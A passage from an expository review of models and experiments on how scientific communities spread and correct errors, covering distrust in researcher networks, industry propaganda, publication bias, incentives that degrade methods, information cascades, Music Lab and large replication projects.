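where m measures how quickly distrust grows. She then averages the belief she would hold if E were real and the belief she would hold if it were not, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If m is 2, she ignores anyone whose belief is 50 or more percentage points from her own.

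Suppose Ian is 60% confident in the new treatment, which works 60% of the time, and he gets 7 successes in 10 patients. His confidence rises to 88%. If Jill started at 30%, full trust in Ian would take her to 68%, but with m = 2 she reaches only 45%. If she started at 20%, full trust would take her to 56%, and she would start testing the treatment herself. With m = 2 she reaches only 27%, which leaves her 61 points below Ian, so she ignores everything else he reports.

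O'Connor and Weatherall simulated groups of 2 to 20 researchers in complete networks. Across all their settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the error and 50% in two lasting camps. They caution that these shares depend on the settings they chose. Lasting camps appear only when m, which sets how quickly distrust grows as beliefs diverge, is above 1. Otherwise, even extreme opponents have some influence on each other. At m = 1, agreement took two or three times as long as with full trust. More distrust also left more researchers believing the falsehood. If researchers treat an opponent's report as a reason to believe the opposite, the two camps become nearly certain of opposing views.

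The paper compares this to the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. One group of physicians believes the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and prescribes long ones. Most physicians disagree, citing randomised trials in which long courses didn't help. Each group has access to the other's evidence but discounts it, either as the work of quacks or as biased by industry. The model shows that such a split can arise among honest people who all want the truth, although it can't establish that the Lyme dispute began this way.

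Researchers who trust everyone can be misled when some sources are biased. In a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, one participant always produces skewed results, and the others do better if they can learn to discount those results. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging sources by whether their data persistently differ from most other people's, which is harder than judging them by their conclusions but less likely to split a community. They also suggest asking neutral researchers to review the evidence, since both camps might trust people whose views are closer to their own.

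### Interested parties who share only what suits them

A biased source can mislead people with genuine data. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, emphasising research that cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds such a campaign to the Bala–Goyal model. The policy makers in the model run no tests and start sceptical of the better treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every genuine result that favours the worse treatment. In many simulations the scientists correctly agreed on which treatment was better, while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

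A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose 20 scientists each test the new treatment on 10 patients per round, and it works 55% of the time. On average, a study has one more success than failures, but by chance about 26% of studies have fewer than five successes. The propagandist therefore has about five studies to pass on each round, which together contain about 16 more failures than successes. To avoid drifting toward the wrong answer, a policy maker has to hear from at least 16 of the 20 scientists. If each study had 100 patients, hearing from two scientists would be enough.

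The main version of the model counts a study twice if the policy maker hears about it from both its author and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but the pattern was similar.

Adding scientists often makes policy makers' beliefs less accurate if they still listen to the same number of scientists, because a larger community produces more misleading results for the propagandist to choose from. Long debates can also mislead policy makers, even though slow deliberation helps scientists in Zollman's model. When the treatments were similarly effective and the studies small, policy makers had more accurate beliefs if the scientists were in a complete network, because the scientists settled the question before the propagandist could share much. When the treatments differed greatly and the studies were bigger, policy makers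 did better if the scientists were in a ring.

Propagandists can also pay for their own studies and publish only the convenient ones. They do best by making each study as small as possible. If the better treatment succeeds 55% of the time, one study of 1,000 patients would probably favour it, but 1,000 studies of one patient each would include about 450 failures to publicise. Funding studies is riskier and more expensive than sharing other people's results, and in a large community it is often less effective.

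In another version of the model, the policy makers got all their information from a journalist who tried to be fair by reporting one result for each side every round. Their beliefs still moved toward the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random. Reporting both sides never made their beliefs more accurate than random reporting did.

### What the models leave out

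The researchers in these models exchange numbers but don't argue about them. They can't point out, for example, that Palmer used the wrong method. *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks* (2023) says the data in such models provide "at least a very limited notion of 'argument'". Radomski and colleagues note that wide circulation also exposes a flawed study to more critics, a benefit of dense networks that the Bala–Goyal model cannot represent.

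The model also makes success easy to recognise. Anyone who keeps testing the new treatment will eventually learn how well it works, because there are only two possible rates and every test measures the right thing. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, dropped this assumption in 2,301 simulations. The simulated scientists built theories of a complex environment and could judge them only against data they had collected, often from parts of the environment where their theories already did well. They consistently overestimated their theories, and more so in more complex environments. When they favoured copying the theories that looked most successful, they discarded bad explanations efficiently but searched more narrowly and missed better ones. Scientists who adjusted whom they learned from so that their theories would look as successful as possible ended up with theories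 that performed worse. In this setting, more testing may not help if scientists keep testing in the same parts of the environment.

The effect of sharing can also depend on what researchers share. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) models researchers comparing two theories of burning. The phlogiston theory implies that a burning solid loses mass by releasing a substance, and the oxygen theory implies that it gains mass. Eight researchers see only how much gas the fire takes up, which both theories predict equally well, and eight see only the change in mass, which favours oxygen. When they told one another only what each theory predicts, the gas observers went on favouring phlogiston. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Sharing their support helped only because the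 researchers with the decisive evidence had reached the right verdict. If they had been misled, it would presumably have spread their error.

Finally, everyone in these models except the propagandist and the biased participant reports what they find, whether or not it is exciting. Real researchers have careers to think about and publish in journals that prefer positive results.

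## Models of what gets published and rewarded

Journal editors who prefer positive results can mislead readers much as the propagandist in the Bala–Goyal model does, even though the editors have no stake in the answer. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this preference affects belief in a single claim.

In one model, teams of researchers test a claim one after another. They publish every positive result but only some negative ones, because authors don't write up the rest or journals reject them. Readers update their belief in the claim by Bayes' rule after each published result. They know the tests' error rates, but they treat the published results as if they were all the results. If belief rises above an upper limit, such as 99.9%, the community treats the claim as fact and stops testing it, an outcome Nissen and colleagues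 call canonization. If belief falls below a lower limit, such as 0.1%, the community drops the claim.

### How testing can spread a false claim

Suppose readers assume that 5% of tests of a false claim come out positive (the false-positive rate) and that 80% of tests of a true claim do (the power). A positive result then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.80/0.05, or 16, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If readers start at even odds, three positive results in a row raise their belief in the claim above 99.9%, but it takes five negative results in a row to lower it below 0.1%.

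Now suppose the claim is false and 1,000 teams test it. About 50 get a positive result and 950 a negative one. Each positive result adds 2.77 to the log odds that the claim is true, and each negative one subtracts 1.56, so 50 positive results offset about 89 negative ones. If journals publish more than 89 of the 950 negative results, or about 9%, belief in the claim falls on average. If they publish fewer, readers become more confident in the false claim on average, and further testing increases their confidence.

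Researchers can also get false positives more often than readers think, for instance by trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked. If the true rate is 20% and readers still assume 5%, the 1,000 teams get 200 positive results, which offset about 356 of the 800 negative ones. The threshold rises to about 44%. In general, if α is the true false-positive rate and readers assume 5%, the threshold is

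α/(1 − α) × 2.77/1.56.

| True false-positive rate | Share of negative results that journals must publish if readers know the rate | Share if readers assume 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 15% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 44% |
| 25% | 29% | 59% |
| 36% | 39% | 100% |

With a true rate above 36%, belief in the false claim would rise even if journals published everything.

These thresholds agree with the simulations by Nissen and colleagues, which give about 10% when the false-positive rate is known to be 5% and about 30% when it is known to be 25%. With 60% power and 5% false positives, average belief in a false claim stops rising when journals publish about 15% of negative results. The paper gives a higher level, about 20%, for making canonization unlikely, because a lucky run of positive results can still establish a false claim when belief drifts slightly downward on average.

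Below the threshold, demanding more evidence does not protect against canonizing a false claim, and with 25% false positives it makes canonization more likely. Chance matters less over a longer series of tests, so the outcome is more likely to follow the average drift, which is toward accepting the false claim.

In the model, the community almost always accepted true claims as facts. Readers' initial beliefs usually made little difference, and mattered a great deal only when tests were very unreliable and the community accepted weak evidence. Most of the errors, in which a false claim was accepted as fact, are therefore persistent but not locked in, because the publication filter would establish the false claim from almost any initial belief.

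### Whether readers allow for the filter

Registered clinical trials give the best measure of the filter, because outsiders can see which trials were never published. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Researchers published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive. Of the 24 negative studies, they published three as negative and five as positive. The share of negative studies published as negative, one in eight, is just above the 9% threshold and far below the 44% one.

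Each reframed study did more harm than a missing one because it counted as evidence for a drug. If all eight papers had concerned a single claim, 24 negative trials would have led readers using the multipliers above to raise their odds almost 10,000-fold.

Readers could correct for publication bias if they knew how strong it was. Suppose journals publish all positive results and 5% of negative ones. About 99% of published tests of a true claim are then positive, compared with 51% for a false claim. A reader who knew this would multiply the odds that a claim is true by only 1.9 after a positive result and divide them by about 40 after a negative one. Belief in false claims would then fall on average, as long as journals published some negative results. But Nissen and colleagues think researchers can seldom estimate how strong the bias is in their own field.

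The filter seems strong in political science too. *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) used language models to extract data from about 100,000 articles published between 2010 and 2024. Fewer than 2% of the articles that used statistics reported only null findings in their abstracts. Articles often test several hypotheses, so this figure doesn't show how often a single negative result gets published.

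Some of the filtering happens before submission. In a Springer Nature survey, *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal*, some researchers thought their null results were worth sharing but had never submitted any. Of these, 69% worried that journals were unlikely to accept them, and about a third saw no incentive to share them.

The filter may now start earlier, when researchers choose what to test. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, gave 26 language models the research puzzles from recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. Human researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, that an expected effect was absent, in only 0.8% of the preprints, and every model did so much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the researchers had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did.

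Bao and colleagues also examined about 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts without a null statement had been falling but rose again after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The timing doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused the rise. Researchers may have taken hypotheses from language models, or moved to topics with larger datasets, where null results are rarer.

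### Which negative results matter most

The same evidence can leave a claim probable or improbable depending on where the claim came from. *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2015) models researchers who test new hypotheses and retest published ones. The base rate is the share of new hypotheses that are true. It may be high in a field with good theory and very low in one that scans thousands of genes for a link to a disease.

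The probabilities below show how the base rate and the quality of the tests interact. The first column assumes that 10% of new hypotheses are true and that tests have 80% power and a 5% false positive rate. The second assumes that 0.1% are true and that tests have 60% power and a 10% false positive rate.

| Positive results in a row | Chance that the claim is true, good conditions | Chance that the claim is true, poor conditions |
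|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 97% | 3% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 18% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 89% |

In good conditions, one successful replication is nearly enough to establish a claim, but in poor conditions, a claim that has passed three tests is still probably false, because the replications are unreliable for the same reasons as the first result. Journals make this worse when they hold back failed replications. McElreath and Smaldino found that when journals did this in a field where few of the hypotheses tested were true, a claim needed at least five more published successes than failures before it was more likely true than false.

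They also concluded that journals can safely leave many negative results about new hypotheses unpublished. In the good conditions above, a negative first test lowers the chance that an already unlikely hypothesis is true from 10% to about 2%. A failed replication matters more, because it lowers the chance from 64% to 27% for a claim that people were starting to accept. In their model, publishing every new negative result can do harm, because researchers who choose at random what to replicate waste time on hypotheses that have already failed.

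Nissen and colleagues doubt that withholding results has such benefits beyond reducing clutter. Readers in McElreath and Smaldino's 2015 model see only a claim's tally, which is the number of published positive results minus the number of negative ones. This can hide most of the evidence. Suppose tests have a 1% false-positive rate and 40% power. One negative result gives a tally of −1 and multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6. Three positive and four negative results also give −1, but they multiply the odds by more than 8,000. Readers who see only tallies may do better if journals discard some data, but they would have no reason to want this if they saw both counts. McElreath and Smaldino also concede that their model leaves out the effort teams waste by repeating one another's unpublished failures.

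In both models, negative results matter most when they concern claims that people already believe. When Nissen and colleagues let negative results become easier to publish as belief in a claim grew, false claims were accepted as fact much less often. Negative results may have become easier to publish in this way for an idea in evolutionary ecology that links bodily symmetry to mating success. The first papers all reported strong associations, and negative findings became more common once the idea was established. Some journals have instead made such findings harder to publish. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) reports that the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* long refused to publish failed replications of studies it had printed.

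### How seldom anyone checks

A replication can itself be wrong, and most claims never get one. Ioannidis (2012), in *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, distinguished four outcomes of discovery and replication, plus two for claims nobody has retested. He roughly estimated how common these outcomes are among positive findings in psychology.

| | Replication is correct | Replication is wrong | No replication |
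|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is correct | Optimal: at most 1% | False nonreplication: far below 1% | Unconfirmed genuine discovery: 43% |
| Discovery is wrong | Self-correcting: at most 1% | Perpetuated fallacy: 2% | Unchallenged fallacy: 53% |

These figures are estimates made before large replication projects measured how many findings hold up. The figures for untested claims assume that 10% of hypotheses are true, average power is 35% and the false positive rate is 5%. Out of 1,000 tests, that gives 35 true positives and 45 false ones, so 56% of positive findings are false. Ioannidis thought the share of unchallenged fallacies could range from 30% to 95%, depending on the subfield and how biased its researchers were.

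The evidence that replications are rare is firmer. A search of the 100 most-cited psychology journals since 1900 found that about 1% of papers were replications. Only 18% of those included a direct repeat of the original study, and only 47% came from an entirely different team. Ioannidis therefore suspected that perpetuated fallacies were the most common result of attempted replications. Researchers who retest their own theory, or one they strongly believe in, are likely to repeat the original bias.

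He blamed the shortage partly on rewards. A psychologist who refutes someone else's claim spends time and money and may get "headaches instead of any credit". In some other fields, refutations are attractive to publish when the original finding is famous and the new test is quick, as in studies linking genes to diseases.

### Methods that spread because they yield papers

Rewards can also change how researchers work, even if nobody responds to them deliberately. Smaldino and McElreath modelled 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each has a level of effort e between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but slower work. With power at 80%, the false-positive rate is

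0.8/(1 + 0.2e),

and a lab starts a new study in any period with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). Labs can publish positive results on new hypotheses but not negative ones, and 10% of new hypotheses are true. These assumptions imply the following output if nobody does replications.

| Effort | False-positive rate | Papers per 100 periods | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
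| 15 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

In each period, one of the older labs closes and a new one opens. The new lab copies the methods of the most successful of ten randomly drawn labs, with small random changes. This copying represents students who take their supervisor's habits with them and researchers who imitate successful colleagues. All the labs started at an effort of 75, and over time effort sank to the bottom of the scale. Careless labs published slightly more true findings than careful ones because they worked faster, but they also published many more false ones.

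Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to the model, under assumptions that favored it. Journals published every replication, and each was worth half as much as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Replication slowed the collapse in effort but didn't prevent it, even when half of all studies were replications.

Replication improved the position of careful labs on average, but only the most successful labs had successors, and some careless labs always escaped exposure. Suppose that each false paper has a 5% chance of exposure. Over 110 periods, a careless lab with an effort of 15 publishes about 22 papers, 15 of them false, and has a 46% chance that nobody exposes any of them. A careful lab with an effort of 75 publishes about nine papers. With the penalty of 100, the careless lab does far worse on average. But in a group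 of five careless and five careful labs, at least one careless lab escapes about 95% of the time and ends up with more than twice as many papers as a careful one. The failure of replication in this model therefore depends on the rule that only the most successful labs have successors. A system that gave secure jobs to everyone with a decent record would select less strongly for luck.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes how a programmer rebuilt the model from its published description without first seeing the code. The main result held, but the original program contained an error. The 2016 paper had reported that when labs could change how often they did replications, the replication rate rose slowly from 1% to about 8%. In the corrected version, it rose to nearly 100% and then fell again.

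The rewards help explain the surge. A replication always earned half a point, while only 12.5% of tests of new hypotheses came out positive at the starting level of effort. Leaving penalties aside, replicating therefore earned four times as much on average as testing a new hypothesis. The reward for replication was meant to prevent low effort, but it didn't depend on how well labs did the work, so quick replications spread and effort fell. Once effort was below about 4, more than half of all new hypotheses tested positive, and testing them again earned more than replicating.

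Evidence from outside the model suggests that rewards degrade methods, but does not establish it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement, although methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22. The selection described in the model would keep power low, but so would ignorance of statistics or a shortage of money for larger studies. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that hiring committees often consider more than the number of papers, which may keep standards up in some fields.

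### When careful work can pay

The decline in the 2016 model depends on assuming that effort doesn't help a lab find true hypotheses. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let labs use effort to choose better hypotheses, for example by working out a theory before running an experiment. A lab with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate gets a positive result in about 24% of its tests if a quarter of its hypotheses are true, but in under 6% if only 1% are. A careful lab therefore publishes less if it puts little effort into theory.

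In their simulations, effort collapsed when every lab had weak hypotheses, 1% of them true, and also when every lab had strong ones, 25% of them true, without having to work for them. When labs had to work to get from 1% toward 25%, high effort survived and false positives stayed near the lowest rate that the field's techniques allowed, even without replication. But low effort was also stable. A community that started with careless labs stayed careless, because a small increase in effort lost them more papers than it gained. This is a form of lock-in, unlike the errors in Nissen and colleagues' model, though it preserves a way of working rather than a particular claim. Adding a small amount of replication let high effort survive in fields with less reliable techniques.

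Careful work also depends on reviewers, who do the checking while readers get most of the benefit. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and papers designed to be accepted, and reviewers who choose between careful checking and a quick look at outward signs of quality. Quick reviews make papers designed for acceptance more rewarding. Those papers take little effort to produce, especially with AI, so they add to reviewers' workload and make quick reviews more tempting.

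Suppose authors gain more from writing papers designed for acceptance than from exploring once more than 40% of reviews are quick, and reviewers gain more from quick reviews than from careful ones once more than 60% of authors write such papers. The community then moves toward exploration and careful review if both shares are below these thresholds, and toward papers designed for acceptance and quick review if both are above. If only one is above, the outcome depends on the exact shares and on whether authors or reviewers adapt faster. When papers designed for acceptance become easier to produce, the 40% threshold falls, so a community can shift toward them and quick review without any change in its rules.

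Liu and colleagues chose their inputs for illustration rather than estimating them from a real conference. In their model, audits and payments for careful reviewing can reverse the decline. Temporary support can have a lasting effect if it moves the community across the boundary between the two outcomes. If the support ends before then, authors and reviewers return to their old habits.

Changes to funding and publishing may be quicker to introduce than new hiring criteria. In *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) found that open-science reforms and lotteries that award grants partly by chance can slow the spread of bad methods.

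## Laboratory and online experiments with people

Experimenters can test the cascade model by giving people private signals of known accuracy and recording what they choose. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first such experiment in 1997. They chose one of two urns at random without telling the participants which. Six people took turns privately seeing a ball drawn from that urn and guessing aloud which urn it was. Each ball had a two-in-three chance of indicating the correct urn, and participants earned money for correct guesses.

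According to the model, a cascade should begin once one urn leads by two guesses. In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report on 45 of Anderson and Holt's sequences. In 64% of them, one urn took a two-guess lead and everyone afterward guessed that urn. In another 27%, someone guessed the other urn after such a lead, and in the rest no urn ever led by two. If people whose evidence is evenly balanced usually follow the ball they drew, the model implies that about 23% of cascades in this game settle on the wrong urn.

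Anderson and Holt's participants did not follow the model exactly. More than a quarter of those whose own ball contradicted a cascade refused to join it. Only about 5% of those whose ball agreed with the cascade went against it, so later participants could treat a refusal as evidence that the person's ball contradicted the cascade.

### What happens in longer sequences

A sequence of six people is too short to show whether a cascade lasts. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, mostly students at two Californian universities. Cascades broke in 92% of the sequences, and most sequences had several cascades. In 84% of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it.

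These breaks favoured the truth, but only slowly. After a wrong cascade broke, the next one was right about 21% of the time and otherwise formed around the same wrong urn. After a right cascade broke, the next one was wrong only about 6% of the time. People with misleading balls guessed more accurately later in the sequence than earlier, so evidence was still accumulating long after the point where, in the model, it should have stopped.

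Cascades lasted much longer when each ball was more informative. The table gives the results for sequences of 20 people. The middle column shows the position of a third person whose ball contradicts two matching guesses, assuming that people with balanced evidence follow their own ball 85% of the time, as they did in these experiments.

| Accuracy of one ball | Odds that the first two people are right | Sequences in which the first cascade lasted to the end |
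|---|---|---|
| 56% | 1.2 to 1 | 5 of 116 |
| 67% | 1.7 to 1 | 12 of 90 |
| 75% | 2.2 to 1 | 28 of 30 |

The last row comes from a single session. It suggests that better private evidence makes a cascade more likely to be right, but makes a wrong cascade less likely to break.

### How much people trust their own evidence

The pattern in the table fits the results of *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010), which pooled 13 experiments of this type. The average player went against their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong were better than 2 to 1. A player who wanted to be right as often as possible would have done so whenever the signal was more likely to be wrong than right. When following others was the better choice, most players did not follow them.

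The size of this bias is disputed. Weizsäcker estimated the value of each choice partly from the signals players happened to draw, which can differ by chance from the true odds. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, instead used the true odds on a largely overlapping dataset of 30,683 decisions. They found that people chose correctly 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. People started to go against their own signal at odds of about 1.6 to 1. In situations where they should have followed others, people earned 87% of what the best choice would have earned them, so most of their mistakes cost them little.

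In both analyses, people favored their own evidence. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, had already found that the rule "follow your own signal" explained their data better than Bayesian reasoning did. Goeree and colleagues estimated that their participants gave their own ball the weight of about two and a half balls.

This habit harms the person who has it but helps everyone who comes later. If the third person in the queue follows her own ball, the fourth can learn from three balls instead of two. Banerjee's diners, by contrast, harmed later diners by ignoring their own signals.

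People can also give others' choices too much weight. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which four people chose at the same time in each round, after seeing choices from earlier rounds. Because the choices in a round all drew on the same earlier choices, a rational player would sometimes have discounted agreement among players enough to choose the opposite of what recent players chose. Participants rarely did this, and they would have done much better by ignoring everyone else. Eyster and Rabin had modelled this double counting. People may therefore copy too little when each choice adds some new evidence, and too much when many choices repeat the same evidence.

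Bikhchandani and colleagues cite experiments in which even financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

### Copying when the evidence is public

Agranov and colleagues tested whether copying still does harm when everyone can see all the evidence. Participants in groups of eight guessed whether an urn held six green balls and four red ones or the reverse. In each of 20 rounds, everyone made a guess and then saw a ball drawn for them and returned to the urn. Some groups could see every member's balls. Others could also see every member's earlier guesses, which added no evidence about the urn.

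Perfect reasoners would have done equally well in both versions. People who could see others' guesses were right about 5% more often and agreed with one another more. When one colour was far ahead in the draws, they chose it almost regardless of what others had guessed. When the two colours were nearly level, they relied heavily on others' guesses and chose the leading colour 79% of the time, compared with 73% in groups that saw only the balls.

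Other people's guesses probably helped because they corrected mistakes in reading the evidence. If seven people each read a close tally correctly 73% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 91% of the time. A tally that confuses one person may confuse others too, so their mistakes may not be fully independent, but the majority still helps if they are partly independent.

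In another part of the experiment, people could see other members' guesses but not their balls. They did better than people who saw only their own balls, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. Larger groups did better when the balls were public. This matches Harel and colleagues' result that extra people speed up learning only a little when they can see only one another's actions.

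Participants in the urn experiments knew how reliable each ball was and that nobody had selected which balls they saw, information that readers of real claims lack. In the models of publication, readers go wrong because they don't know how often tests mislead or how many negative results are missing.

### Music Lab

Popularity can also mislead people by determining what they look at. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied this using Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Their two experiments had 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers and young adults.

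In each experiment, the site assigned every visitor at random to one of nine "worlds". In one world, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of the other eight, about 700 people also saw how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. The download counts all started at zero. Visitors chose what to listen to, rated each song from one to five stars while it played, and could then download it.

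The eight worlds with counts were like eight reruns of history with the same songs and similar people. In the world without counts, nobody knew what others had chosen, so each song's share of downloads measured its appeal.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, the worlds with counts listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. Salganik and colleagues measured two outcomes:

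- **Inequality** is how unevenly downloads were spread across the songs. It would be zero if every song had the same share.
- **Unpredictability** is how much a song's share of downloads differed between two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds.

Showing the counts made songs' success more unequal and more variable between worlds. In each experiment, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds with counts than in the world without them, and songs' shares of downloads varied more between those eight worlds than between random halves of the world without counts. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. Songs with more appeal did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other outcome was possible. Songs of middling appeal varied most in rank, while the most appealing songs varied most in their share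 of downloads.

There is better evidence that the counts had an effect than that ranking the songs made it stronger. Visitors were randomly assigned to worlds within each experiment, but the two experiments ran one after the other and drew different groups of people. Women and girls made up 36% of participants in the first and 74% in the second. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this difference mattered much.

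The totals also suggest that the counts mainly affected which songs people tried, not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. In the first experiment, visitors downloaded 30% of the songs they listened to if they could see the counts and 29% if they couldn't. In the second, the figures were 40% and 39%. This is not conclusive, because totals can hide changes for individual songs. But visitors listened to fewer than four of the 48 songs on average, so an appealing song could get few downloads because few people tried it.

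### Whether popularity recovers

Salganik and Watts went further in 2008 by showing people false information about which songs were popular. Songs with high appeal eventually recovered in that study, according to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which repeated Music Lab with language models. The recovery is reassuring about the best songs, but less so about the middling ones, whose rank had varied most from world to world in the original experiments.

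In 2022 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt reanalysed the original Music Lab data. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the songs' appeal in the world where people saw no download counts. The later downloads matched that appeal more closely, so popularity was moving back toward what people liked when they chose independently.

Salganik and colleagues judged that inequality and unpredictability were fairly stable by the end of the experiments, and expected similar results with more participants. They can be right even if new listeners had started to choose better, because a running total includes all the early downloads and can stay distorted for a long time.

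How the site displayed the songs may affect how fast this happens. Hashemi and colleagues compared two predictors of a song's later success among the human participants: its share of downloads among the first 30 people in the same world, and its appeal in the world without download counts. Appeal predicted later success better when the songs were in random order, while the early download share did so when the site ranked them by downloads.

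Other experiments confirm that small accidents at the start can have lasting effects. Lev Muchnik and colleagues found in 2013 that one arbitrary positive rating led later people to follow it, even though it had nothing to do with quality. In a 2019 experiment by Michael Macy and colleagues, groups of partisans took one side of a policy issue in some trials and the opposite side in others, depending on early choices. But later analyses of some experiments in this literature found that wrong cascades tended to correct themselves.

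### Seeing other people's estimates

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that social influence reduced the diversity of people's estimates, on which the "wisdom of crowds" depends. The average of many guesses can be accurate even when most of the guesses are poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. For any set of guesses,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the guesses.

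To see what can happen when the variance falls, suppose the true value is 100 and four people guess 70, 90, 120 and 140.

| | Guesses | Average | Gap between lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone guesses alone | 70, 90, 120, 140 | 105 | 70 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the group's average | 87.5, 97.5, 112.5, 122.5 | 105 | 35 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the highest guess | 105, 115, 130, 140 | 122.5 | 35 |

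In the second row, the group is no more accurate than before, but an onlooker who takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust it more. In the third row, the group's error has grown from 5 to 22.5, even though the average squared error of the individual guesses has fallen slightly. Listening to one another can therefore make people's guesses more accurate on average while making the group as a whole less accurate.

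### What let the errors fade

Music Lab had two features that helped popularity recover. People kept listening to songs for themselves, and listening was enough to tell them whether they liked a song. A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much each feature matters. It follows average behaviour and ignores chance.

Suppose half the people who hear song A download it, but only 30% of those who hear song B do. By chance, B starts with 90 downloads and A with 10. Each new visitor listens to one song. If visitors always choose in proportion to the download counts, A still catches up, because each listen to A is more likely to produce a download, but this takes about 12,600 listens. If one visitor in five ignores the counts and picks a song at random, A catches up after about 3,200 listens.

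Now suppose that listeners can't tell which song is better, and download either one 40% of the time. If everyone follows the counts, B keeps its 90% share. If one visitor in five picks at random, the shares slowly even out, but A never overtakes B. Independent sampling speeds up the correction, but only if people can judge what they sample.

The recovery in Music Lab may not carry over to factual claims. Music Lab defined a song's appeal as what listeners chose on their own, so listeners as a group could not be wrong about it. But people who read that stress causes ulcers can't tell from reading it whether it's true, and a false claim may be more appealing at first than the true one. Checking the claim takes a test that most readers can't run, so correction depends on whether someone else runs it and whether readers hear the result.

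## Replication projects and what happens to claims that fail

Over the past decade or so, researchers have organised large projects to test published claims that most readers cannot test themselves. The results roughly measure how much error there is to correct in the social sciences. They also let others check whether people use a claim less after it fails.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the replications from SCORE, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. The researchers randomly drew papers published from 2009 to 2018 in 54 well-known journals in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology, and selected claims of positive results. Most of these claims had reached statistical significance, which means that data so extreme would turn up less than 5% of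 the time if there were no effect. Teams tested 274 claims from 164 papers, either by collecting new data or by analysing existing data that the original authors had not used. Other researchers reviewed each plan beforehand. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The replications found a significant effect in the same direction for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers supplied several claims, and if each paper counts once, the rate is 49.3%. For about 40% of papers, the replication found no significant effect, and for about 10% it found a significant one with a different pattern. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but there were only 13 education papers, and chance could easily produce differences of this size.

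Effects were also much smaller in the replications. The median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Some of this drop would occur even if nobody had made a mistake, because journals mostly print significant results. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that about 90% of 3,066 reported results were significant. The median original study had 206 participants, and a correlation in a study of that size has to reach about 0.14 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.10, every significant positive result from such a study overstates it.

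The sample was not fully random, because the teams could take on only what they had the time, money and skill to do. They started work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Expensive studies might replicate at a different rate than cheap ones.

### What a failed replication establishes

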